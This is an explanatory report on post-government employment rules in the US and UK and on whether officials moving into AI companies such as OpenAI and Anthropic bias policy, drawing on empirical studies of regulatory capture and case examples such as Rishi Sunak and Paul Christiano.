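None of these bans prevents behind-the-scenes help. In another of the regulation's examples, a former official joins a company whose contract she used to administer. She may write a paper for her new colleagues that names the people to contact at her old agency and suggests what to say to them. But if she intends officials to know that the advice comes from her, it counts as a communication, even if a colleague delivers it. She may never use non-public information to benefit herself or her employer.

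### Defence, intelligence and Congress

The Defense Department's most senior officials face stricter limits. Section 1045 of the 2018 defence act bars three- and four-star officers, and civilians of equivalent rank, from lobbying the department for two years after they leave. The ban lasts one year for one- and two-star officers. Unlike section 207, this law also covers helping others prepare to lobby, so a recently retired general may not draft talking points for an AI company's meeting with Pentagon leaders. It does not affect the army officer with 16 years' service described earlier, because he is too junior.

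Laws that Congress passed in 2022 bar people who held designated intelligence posts from working for a foreign government, or advising one on security matters, for 30 months after they leave unless they get a waiver. The ban is permanent for China, Russia and several other countries. It also covers companies that a foreign government controls or mostly finances, so a former analyst should check who owns a state-backed AI company abroad before applying to it. For one year after leaving, senior officials from any executive agency also may not help a foreign government influence the United States, even behind the scenes.

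In Congress, a one-year lobbying ban applies to former aides who earned at least 75% of a member's salary, or $130,500 based on a salary of $174,000. A covered aide from a House member's personal office may not lobby that office, and a covered committee aide may not lobby the committee's members and staff. Covered Senate aides may not lobby anyone in the Senate. The ban does not stop former aides from lobbying federal agencies immediately. Many junior aides earn too little for the ban to apply, although Senate rules bar any aide who becomes a lobbyist from lobbying their old office for a year. The ban's salary threshold is different from the $151,661 at which House staff must file financial disclosures, according to the House Ethics Committee's *2026 Annual Pay Memo* (2026).

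### The missing ethics pledge

Recent presidents have usually required political appointees to sign a pledge that goes further than the law. President Biden's appointees promised not to lobby their former agencies or senior White House staff for two years. Mondaq's *Ethics Changes For Trump Administration Appointees* explains that they also promised not to help others lobby for one year, which closed the main gap in section 207. President Trump revoked this pledge on his first day back in office. He had not replaced it by late November 2026, so no such pledge binds current appointees.

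Even presidential pledges have proved weak. Trump's first-term pledge included a five-year lobbying ban, but he cancelled it as he left the White House in 2021, according to *Moving away from his promise, Trump lets “revolving door” restrictions lapse* (Headley, 2026). When he revoked Biden's pledge, he apparently released Biden's former appointees from it as well.

Some officials have already used the extra freedom. *Former Trump Officials Are Lobbying the Agencies They Just Left* (Shaw, 2026) describes a lobbyist who ran oil and gas leasing policy at the Interior Department until the spring of 2026. By July, a newly formed gas company was paying $380,000 a quarter for his services. Congress could make stricter limits permanent. *Susie Wiles' exit won't fix Trump's corruption problem* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times, supports the Drain the Swamp Act, a bill that would write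 earlier presidents' ethics rules into law.

In November 2026 the White House began requiring its staff to get legal approval before meeting registered lobbyists on the premises. The policy doesn't cover unregistered consultants. *K Street’s big eyeroll to Stephen Miller* (Barnes and Gangitano) reports that lobbyists said meetings would probably move to nearby clubs and restaurants, much as they moved to a coffee shop under President Obama.

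### A Commerce official with three job offers

Suppose a GS-14 official leaves the Commerce Department on 31 March 2027. She helped draft a rule on chip exports at BIS, then moved to CAISI, where she negotiated an agreement that lets the government test one AI company's models. That company, a think tank and an advocacy group have all offered her jobs. The one-year ban doesn't apply to her because she isn't senior enough.

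| Employer | What she may not do | Duration | What she may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Argue the company's case on the testing agreement to federal officials, or attend a meeting to support it | As long as the agreement lasts, including extensions | Advise colleagues on the agreement, discuss the chip rule with BIS, lobby Congress on both |
| Think tank | Send officials recommendations on the agreement on the think tank's behalf | The same | Publish research on both, speak at large public conferences, brief BIS on the chip rule |
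| Advocacy group | Ask officials to change or end the agreement on the group's behalf, even as a volunteer | The same | Campaign in public and in Congress on both, ask BIS to change the chip rule |

Her work on the chip rule does not restrict her, because the rule applies to all exporters. She could help the AI company apply to BIS for a licence under the rule, provided she had not worked on that application in government. Government work directed at one company would be different. For example, an official who worked on BIS's private notice to Nvidia in August 2022 would probably have to avoid representing Nvidia on that notice, although she could discuss the wider rule that followed.

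The testing agreement is with an identified company, so it is a matter with specific parties. She may not argue even about clauses she didn't draft, because the law treats the agreement as one matter. Extending it to the company's next model would normally continue the same matter. A separate agreement that others negotiated after she left would usually be a new matter, unless the original had provided for it. If she had also supervised a colleague's talks with a second developer in her final year, she could not represent anyone before the government on those talks until 31 March 2029.

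At the company, she could explain to colleagues how CAISI officials think and help plan the next meeting. She should not attend it, because even sitting silently beside the company's negotiators could count as an attempt to influence officials. She would also have had to stop working on the agreement in government as soon as she approached the company about a job. While they were discussing the offer, she would have had to stay out of the chip rule too if it affected the company's finances, for instance because the company planned data centres abroad. She is still free to lobby on that rule after she leaves government, because it is a general rule.

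A think tank job conflicts least with these limits, since most of the work is publishing. She could write a newspaper article criticising the agreement, even if CAISI staff were likely to read it. She could also speak about it at a large conference that the government did not sponsor, as long as many attendees were not federal employees. If she had held an SCI clearance, she might need prepublication review first. CAISI could invite her to give her views on the agreement, but they would have to be her own, and the think tank could not direct what she said.

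The same ban may burden the advocacy group more than the company. A large company can send another lobbyist to CAISI and keep her as an adviser. At a small group, she may be the only person who understands model testing, and the ban would keep her out of the meetings where that knowledge is most useful. She could still discuss the agreement with members of Congress and their aides, because the ban covers only contact with the executive and judicial branches. If an aide invited someone from CAISI to join the discussion, she would have to stop arguing the group's case.

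A separate rule bars some officials who handle a procurement worth more than $10 million from accepting pay from the contractor for a year. A testing agreement under which the government buys nothing would not normally trigger this ban, but an official who worked on one should get written advice before accepting a job offer from the company.

### The British rules and Rishi Sunak

In the United Kingdom, the Business Appointment Rules cover ministers and civil servants at every level. Officials who need approval apply before taking an outside job, and the government can delay the move or restrict their work, normally for up to two years after they leave. A mid-level official at the AI Security Institute with the same three job offers would apply to her own department, which might bar her from advising the company on government contracts as well as from lobbying.

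The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised former ministers and the most senior officials until it closed on 13 October 2025. Two bodies now share its work (*ACOBA's closure* (2025)). The Civil Service Commission advises special advisers and civil servants at director general level and above, while departments still handle the vast majority of cases (*Advising on exits* (Civil Service Commission, 2025)). Former ministers apply to Sir Laurie Magnus, the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards. Politicians, who used to sit on ACOBA, no longer help advise civil servants (*Politicians won't be part of new civil service revolving-doors regulation system* (Markson, 2025)).

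Shortly before it closed, ACOBA considered two part-time advisory jobs for Rishi Sunak, who had been prime minister until July 2024. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic and its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Microsoft set nearly identical conditions. For two years after leaving office, Sunak was not to:

- lobby the UK government for the company, or use his government contacts to help it
- start any contact with the government on its behalf
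- advise it on bids for government contracts or on their terms
- advise it on anything beyond strategy, economics and geopolitics, or on subjects that conflicted with his work as prime minister

He also may not use privileged information from his time in office, and that condition has no end date. He told the committee that he would give his pay from both companies to a charity he had founded with his wife.

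These conditions restricted the advice Sunak could give inside each company, whereas section 207 mostly leaves such advice unrestricted. The time-limited conditions ran for two years from the date he left office. He took up the jobs about 15 months after that date, so these conditions applied for only about nine months and ended in July 2026. A separate rule bars him from paid lobbying as long as he remains a member of Parliament.

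The similarity between the letters is also a reason for doubt. While prime minister, Sunak had met Anthropic only in a group, and the company had only a non-binding agreement with the government, signed after he left. Microsoft, by contrast, was a major government supplier, with sales of about £1.4 billion a year, and Sunak had announced its £2.5 billion investment in Britain. The committee found no sign that either job was a reward for his decisions in office. The two jobs were very similar, which may explain the matching conditions. But the committee relied heavily on assurances from Sunak and the companies that he would not lobby.

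### How often governments enforce the rules

Breaking section 207 is punishable by up to five years in prison, but US prosecutors seldom bring cases. The Office of Government Ethics' annual survey of prosecutions under the conflict-of-interest laws counted five new cases for 2001 (Comstock 2002), ten for 2002 (Comstock 2003), ten for 2003 (Glynn 2004), six for 2004 (Glynn 2005) and twelve for 2006 (Cusick 2007). That is about nine a year, in a civilian workforce of more than two million. The figures are old, and they include other offences, such as working on a matter in which an official had a financial interest, so cases about later employment were rarer still.

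A more recent case involved Richard Olson, a former US ambassador to the United Arab Emirates and Pakistan. In 2022 he pleaded guilty to offences that included helping Qatar influence American officials within a year of leaving government. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a fine of about $93,000. His case shows that prosecutors sometimes bring charges, even against prominent people, but the punishment can be far below the maximum.

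A low number of prosecutions could mean that most former officials obey the law or that violations go unnoticed. Many ask ethics officials for advice and avoid obvious mistakes, but agencies don't routinely monitor what former staff say in private calls. Oversight also depends on the administration. In February 2025, President Trump forced out the head of the Office of Government Ethics (Fortune, 2025).

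Britain has no comparable count of prosecutions because breaking the Business Appointment Rules is not a crime. ACOBA could publish a letter saying that someone had broken them, but it could not impose a fine. In June 2023 it found that Boris Johnson had clearly broken the rules by telling it about his new Daily Mail column only half an hour before the public announcement, but he kept the column. When the government announced ACOBA's closure, it said it would expect former ministers who seriously broke the rules to repay their severance pay. For someone who wants to keep working in AI policy in either country, the greater risk is probably to their reputation, since they could lose the trust that made them worth hiring if a finding is published or an old colleague complains.

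## Whether moves into AI companies bias public decisions

A former official can obey every rule on later employment and still have made worse decisions in office because she hoped for a company job. The law punishes particular acts, such as lobbying the government on a contract she once handled, but it does little about a finding she softened or a question she chose not to ask while in office.

The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the industries it regulates or buys from. Critics fear that it leads to regulatory capture, in which a public body serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier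 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the process "need not be a corrupt one" and uses the danger of capture to argue against a central AI regulator.

### Four charges and the replies to them

Critics most often argue that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. A tester at CAISI who wanted to work for Anthropic, for example, might describe a dangerous flaw in its model as minor. Others reply that officials can also show employers their skill by being tough. A company that wants help preparing its models for government tests needs someone who knows how testers find faults, and finding a serious fault is good evidence of that knowledge. An official's incentives therefore depend on whether employers are paying for expertise or influence.

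Critics also say that former officials get access that others lack. The research on lobbyists supports this for former congressional aides, whose lobbying revenue falls when their old boss leaves office. Former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, also filed 789 notices over five years that they intended to represent outside companies before it, Chicago Booth reports. Some filed within days of leaving. The notices don't show whether the former staff got what their clients wanted. Officials can learn from well-informed visitors, but this justifies the access only if those with other interests, such as consumer groups, can get meetings as easily.

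A third charge is that companies hire former officials for their inside knowledge. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that companies recruit mainly from the agencies that regulate them most. When the regulation a company faced rose by one standard deviation, it appointed between 10.3% and 28.9% more former regulators than the average. Companies probably use much of this knowledge to obey the rules. A chip exporter that hires someone from BIS may make fewer mistakes in its licence applications. But the same person could tell the exporter which transactions BIS rarely checks, and an outsider can't know from the appointment which kind of help the company wanted.

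The last charge is that people who enter government from a company, or return to it after working for one, may sincerely believe that what suits the industry suits the country. ProMarket describes a possible case of this "cultural capture" at the SEC. As of January 2020, none of the upper or middle managers in its enforcement division had worked for the lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders. These managers could favor companies without being offered anything, because they had spent their careers hearing one side's view of what a reasonable case looks like.

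The usual reply is that government needs people who understand the industry. Few people outside the AI companies have trained or tested a frontier model, so an agency that refused to hire from those companies would struggle to do its job. If the White House did remove Collin Burns from CAISI because he had worked for Anthropic, it avoided a possible bias but lost a director who knew how such models are built.

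Some critics would still prefer a strict ban. Sheila Bair, who led the agency that insures US bank deposits, wanted regulators barred for life from working for financial institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. The drawback is that a ban would make recruitment harder. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of people who started work in bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with only 64% of those who started in 2008. The most educated left soonest. An AI engineer who can already earn far more in a company would have little reason to spend three years at CAISI if doing so closed off most of her later career.

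### Tests on patents, securities and banks

The best evidence that officials favour future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Many examiners leave after a few years for much higher pay at law firms that file patent applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018, revised 2024) linked 1,023,669 applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

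Two features of the patent office make the comparison unusually reliable. The office assigns applications within each technical unit roughly at random, so examiners can't choose easy ones from a favoured firm. Each examiner also handles applications from many firms, so the economists could compare how the same examiner treated a future employer and other firms. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firm that later hired them. An examiner who approved 67 of every 100 applications from other firms would have approved about 76 to 79 from the future employer.

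Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether examiners had an innocent reason for favouring their later employers, such as admiring a firm's work and then applying for a job there. Examiners were also 6.2% to 11% more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as the one that hired them, where they might have found work but did not. The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who left government also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while those who stayed did not. Patents that examiners granted to their later employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations in other patents, which suggests that the inventions were less important.

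This bias can arise without a deal, since an examiner may simply avoid annoying a firm she might want to join. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results alone do not justify a ban on such moves. The prospect of a private job may attract better examiners and make them work harder, and the study's data can't be used to weigh those gains against the bias.

Research on the SEC suggests the opposite. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms, and the rest had gone elsewhere. Because 93% of cases settled, the researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors brought a parallel criminal case, and whether the SEC charged the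 chief executive personally, rather than by wins and losses.

Lawyers who left the SEC for private firms collected more in damages than their colleagues, and their cases were no less likely to involve criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive. The toughest were those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm of this kind, those who joined one at the 75th percentile of SEC specialisation had 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. The most able lawyers may have been both tougher and more likely to get these jobs. The result held after several attempts to control for ability, though, and the public got tougher enforcement whatever the explanation.

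deHaan and colleagues also found some leniency. Lawyers bound for specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the agency's leaders, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. In both settings, connections may count for more than courtroom skill. A smaller sample of lawyers who had come from private firms showed no systematic difference from their colleagues, which is mild evidence against the charge that recruits from industry bring its views with them.

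The SEC study covers only cases in which the agency filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer's client could have advised against filing, and that case would not appear in the data. The study also leaves out rulemaking and the agency's leaders. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that such statistics may miss subtler effects. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) consider the research on ordinary SEC staff inconclusive and think the neglected risk lies with the agency's elite.

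Evidence on bank regulators is broader but less direct. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi 2014) used the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former regulators. About 10% of the people in the sample moved between regulation and industry each year (Cochrane 2014). Movement in both directions was higher when enforcement was intense. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, one would expect more of them to join banks when enforcement was lax.

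Lucca and colleagues think this fits what they call regulatory schooling, in which people learn complicated rules in government and banks pay for that knowledge. This is only partly reassuring, because regulators would then have a reason to favor complicated rules. The study also records only when people changed jobs, not how they treated particular banks. A supervisor who was lenient to her future employer during a period of tough enforcement would look the same in these figures as an honest colleague.

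Another approach is to measure what officials give up to keep the option of a company job. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao used federal payroll records to study the one-year lobbying ban, which applies only to officials paid above a certain salary. They found that salaries bunched just below the threshold, mostly in agencies with broad powers and frequent contact with high-paying industries. In those agencies, about a third of the affected regulators appeared to give up roughly 5% of their potential pay to stay below the threshold. These regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules. So at least some officials plan early for a move to industry, and the ban itself changes how they behave while still in government.

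### Which findings apply to AI

The results for patent examiners and SEC lawyers conflict less than they seem to. An examiner can favour a firm without anyone noticing, because supervisors approve most decisions with little scrutiny, whereas judges, reporters and rival firms can see what an SEC lawyer does in open litigation. The employers' interests also differ. A firm that files patents benefits directly from a generous examiner, but a law firm that defends companies against the SEC loses little when the SEC is tough, and may even gain clients.

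Decisions on chip exports most closely resemble decisions on patents. A BIS licensing officer considers a named company's application, the company benefits if she approves it, and much of the reasoning is secret. Unlike with patents, other departments also review many of these applications, which gives some protection against bias. Government purchases of AI systems are similar, since an official can favour one bidder when scoring proposals.

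Model testing gives officials reasons to be both tough and lenient. Finding a new way to make a model help with a cyberattack favours toughness, because it demonstrates valuable skill and the model's developer is the first to learn of it. But a tester's likely employer is the company under test, not a law firm that profits from disputes, and there are so few such companies that she has reason to avoid offending any of them. Testing is also voluntary, as the Associated Press explains in an article carried by ABC News, so officials have reason to stay on good terms with developers even if none of them wants a job there. CAISI's recent silence weakens the incentive to be tough, because a report the center doesn't publish can't impress outsiders.

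Most of the important AI decisions so far have been rules and strategies, the kinds of decisions for which there is the least evidence about bias. Chip controls affect dozens of companies in different ways, and there is no measure of favorable treatment comparable to a granted patent. The payroll study suggests some caution about rule writers, but it covers the whole government. There is hardly any statistical evidence about senior officials, who have the most influence and the best job offers.

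Research on capture in AI policy relies mainly on what insiders say. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried most that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting by companies came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in nine. Deference to high-status companies and influence over the media each came up in seven.

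Hiring former officials was not among these six most common answers, so on this evidence banning such hires would leave most of the perceived problem in place. Companies can, for example, send their own evidence to an agency in the public comments that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines. But 17 interviews are a small sample, and the experts described what they thought happened. The interviews also took place before many Biden administration officials joined AI companies.

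### A count of former Biden officials

The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence in the executive branch, has tried to count the former senior Biden officials in the AI industry. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 on 3 August. The total had passed 100 by 12 August, according to its newsletter *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), which is also the source of the company figures and examples given here.

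| Company | Former officials | One example | New work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | Katrina Mulligan, a senior Pentagon official for special operations | Leads national security partnerships with the government |
| Anthropic | 14 | Joel Meyer, who set up the first AI task force at Homeland Security | Leads work with civilian federal agencies |
| Meta | 9 | Molly Montgomery, a deputy assistant secretary of state | Director of public policy |
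| Palantir | 3 | Thomas Puppi, who directed cyber plans and operations at the Pentagon | Senior counsellor |

The list needs checking, because the newsletter's heading gives three people for Palantir while the text gives two and names both. The larger figures are probably about right, since the researchers checked work histories against professional biographies and government records.

The headline total is easy to misread because the group counts nine kinds of organisation as part of the AI industry, including chip makers, lobbying groups, venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI start-ups, and consultancies with AI clients. Only 45 people, fewer than half of those on the list, work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The group also decided who was senior based on people's titles and the scope of their work, which leaves room for judgement.

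A count of people who joined the industry is hard to interpret without the number who could have joined. If 2,000 former officials met the group's definition of senior, 100 would be one in twenty, but it would be one in five if only 500 did. The researchers searched for former officials at AI companies, so they have no matching list of those who went to banks, universities or law firms. They also don't compare Biden's officials with those of earlier presidents. AI companies have grown enormously since 2021, and any large new industry would have hired a lot of people who were looking for work in January 2025.

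The Revolving Door Project concedes that the Trump administration's attacks on the civil service may have pushed out some senior officials who had planned to stay. It replies that these officials had plenty of other possible employers, so their choice of an AI company is revealing. That argument may be fair for someone who took a lobbying job, but it is much less fair for someone whose expertise is in frontier AI, because few employers outside the industry can use it.

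The tracker contains no evidence that any of these people favoured a future employer while in office. Tarun Chhabra, who is on the list, now works for Anthropic, which supports the chip controls he helped design. But he had called for such controls before he joined the administration, so the company probably hired him partly because they already agreed. The group has a stronger case for asking the next Democratic administration to keep such people out of senior posts, particularly in AI policy and procurement. Someone who has spent four years selling a company's models to the government would be a poor choice to run an agency's AI purchases.

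A count limited to one Democratic administration also leaves out moves into and out of President Trump's. The same group's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (Revolving Door Project, 2026) reports that 12 of the 13 members of the president's science and technology council are executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. David Sacks, one of the council's chairs, was the White House's lead adviser on AI until March 2026. He remained a technology investor in that role, although he sold some holdings and received ethics waivers. An adviser who owns shares in AI companies has a more immediate conflict of interest than one who might apply for a job there in three years. The group is far from neutral, as the tracker's title shows.

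Companies hire from Trump's administration as well. Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the army, joined OpenAI in November 2026 as senior counsellor for national security modernisation, a new position. The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026) reports that his work will include dealing with government officials. Carter's *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit* (2026) reports that he had left the Pentagon two months earlier. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of Trump's AI plan, joined OpenAI in July. In Britain, Matt Clifford stepped down as chair of the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency in September and joined Anthropic. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) lists Ball's and Clifford's moves among the reasons that some observers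 suspect the companies of trying to influence regulation.

### Fellows and advisers with outside funding

Private money can also influence policy without anyone joining a company. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for Horizon fellows in congressional offices and agencies that worked on AI. Critics told Politico that the fellows drew attention away from present harms such as discrimination and towards possible catastrophes and rules that would suit the leading AI companies. Horizon and its funder denied that the programme had a policy agenda. That December, Politico reported that a scientific association had placed another group of fellows in the Senate with money from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google.

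Documents released in 2026 concern Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan, who shaped the Biden administration's chip policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Buchanan from CSET, the think tank Matheny had led. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time the two men entered the White House. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls that Buchanan had helped design.

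Senator Ted Cruz had written to agencies in 2024 that such arrangements raised "reasonable concerns" that fellows were serving their organisations' funders and not the public, and he named Moskovitz. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Biden and Trump had both used the Act to hire AI experts. The article gives no reply from Matheny.

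The documents provide weak support for the charge that Buchanan served Anthropic. Georgetown University kept paying his salary while he worked in government, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan had also argued for chip controls before he entered government, and four departments backed them for their own reasons. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The transfer answers some of the concern about personal profit, but it came after the decisions in question.

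A better objection in the article is that donors tend to support people who already agree with them. A foundation can influence decisions without instructing any fellow if it has paid for the training and early careers of many people who share its view of AI risk, while people with other views can't afford to spend a year in Congress. This objection applies more to Horizon fellows than to Buchanan, because Horizon pays their salaries while they serve. If more foundations with different priorities funded placements, or Congress paid for its own experts, no single donor would have as much influence. Meanwhile, a fellow can tell the host office who funds the programme and which companies the funder has invested in, and ask to stay off work that directly affects those companies.

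### Questions to ask about a particular move

Statistics about patent examiners can't show whether a particular official behaved properly. Five questions help distinguish an ordinary job change from a worrying one.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the official decide? | General rules, or decisions that went against the company | A licence, contract or test result that helped it |
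| When did talks about the job begin? | After those decisions, with a recusal from the first contact | Before them, or on a date nobody will give |
| What are the new duties? | Work inside the company, away from the old office | Persuading former colleagues |
| What does any recusal cover? | Named subjects, including rivals, with someone checking | A general promise to avoid conflicts |
| Who gains money? | The official has no stake in the old office's decisions | The official holds shares that those decisions could move |

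Paul Christiano's appointment to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is a hard case because he did not leave government to take it. He led research at OpenAI on making AI systems safe from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, and joined what is now CAISI in 2024. The Foundation's September 2026 announcement said he was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI. Financial News reported that he had left CAISI but still advised a government safety office in the Commerce Department. The Foundation's account is closer to the source, but the conflict of interest is similar in either case because he would be advising the government while sitting on the board.

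Little is publicly known about what he decided. He helped to design and run the government's tests of leading models, so he probably influenced how it judged OpenAI's. Nobody has published a list of the findings he worked on or said whether any of them helped the company. It is also unknown when he and OpenAI began to discuss the board seat. That date matters because his legal duty to stay out of matters affecting the company began with those talks.

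His new duties are more reassuring. He sits on the Foundation's safety and security committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI, and attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. The committee can halt the release of a model under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, according to a passage quoted by a commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, an online copy of his explanation. If he uses that power, the appointment could make OpenAI more cautious. He has no announced role in lobbying, but OpenAI gains credibility from having a well-known safety researcher on its board, even if he never says anything in its favour.

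The recusal is unusually broad. Christiano will stay out of all OpenAI matters at CAISI and all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. Including other companies matters because a damaging finding about Anthropic's latest model, for example, could help OpenAI. It is unclear whether the recusal covers some other work, such as advice on general testing standards that every developer would have to meet, and the announcement names no one to check compliance. The recusal also excludes him from most of the government work he is best qualified to do.

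Christiano wrote in the comments that he held no OpenAI equity when he joined government and holds none now. That removes the most obvious financial conflict, although the announcement does not say whether directors are paid. He confirmed that when he left OpenAI in 2021 he signed its standard exit agreement, which other commenters said restricted criticism of the company, but he disputed one critic's account of its legal and practical effect. Few people outside OpenAI had known that he signed it, and his government colleagues would have had good reason to want to know.

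In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts that risk at about 15% over the next three years and says that his joining is not an endorsement. He asks people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Few people trying to please an employer would write this. One critic in the comments argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, himself included, to act with less integrity. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some experts to give up their public voice to work inside powerful institutions, as long as others stayed independent.

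The available evidence gives little reason to suspect that the appointment was a trade of favours, but holding both posts at once is harder to defend. OpenAI gets a director who knows how the government tests models, and even if he never reveals anything confidential, rival developers may hesitate to share secrets with an office that employs him. CAISI would lose little if he resigned from the advisory post, because he is now barred from so much of his government work, and his resignation would remove most of the problem. If he stays, the Commerce Department could publish the date of his first talks with OpenAI, the evaluations he had worked on by then, and the name of the official who enforces his recusal.
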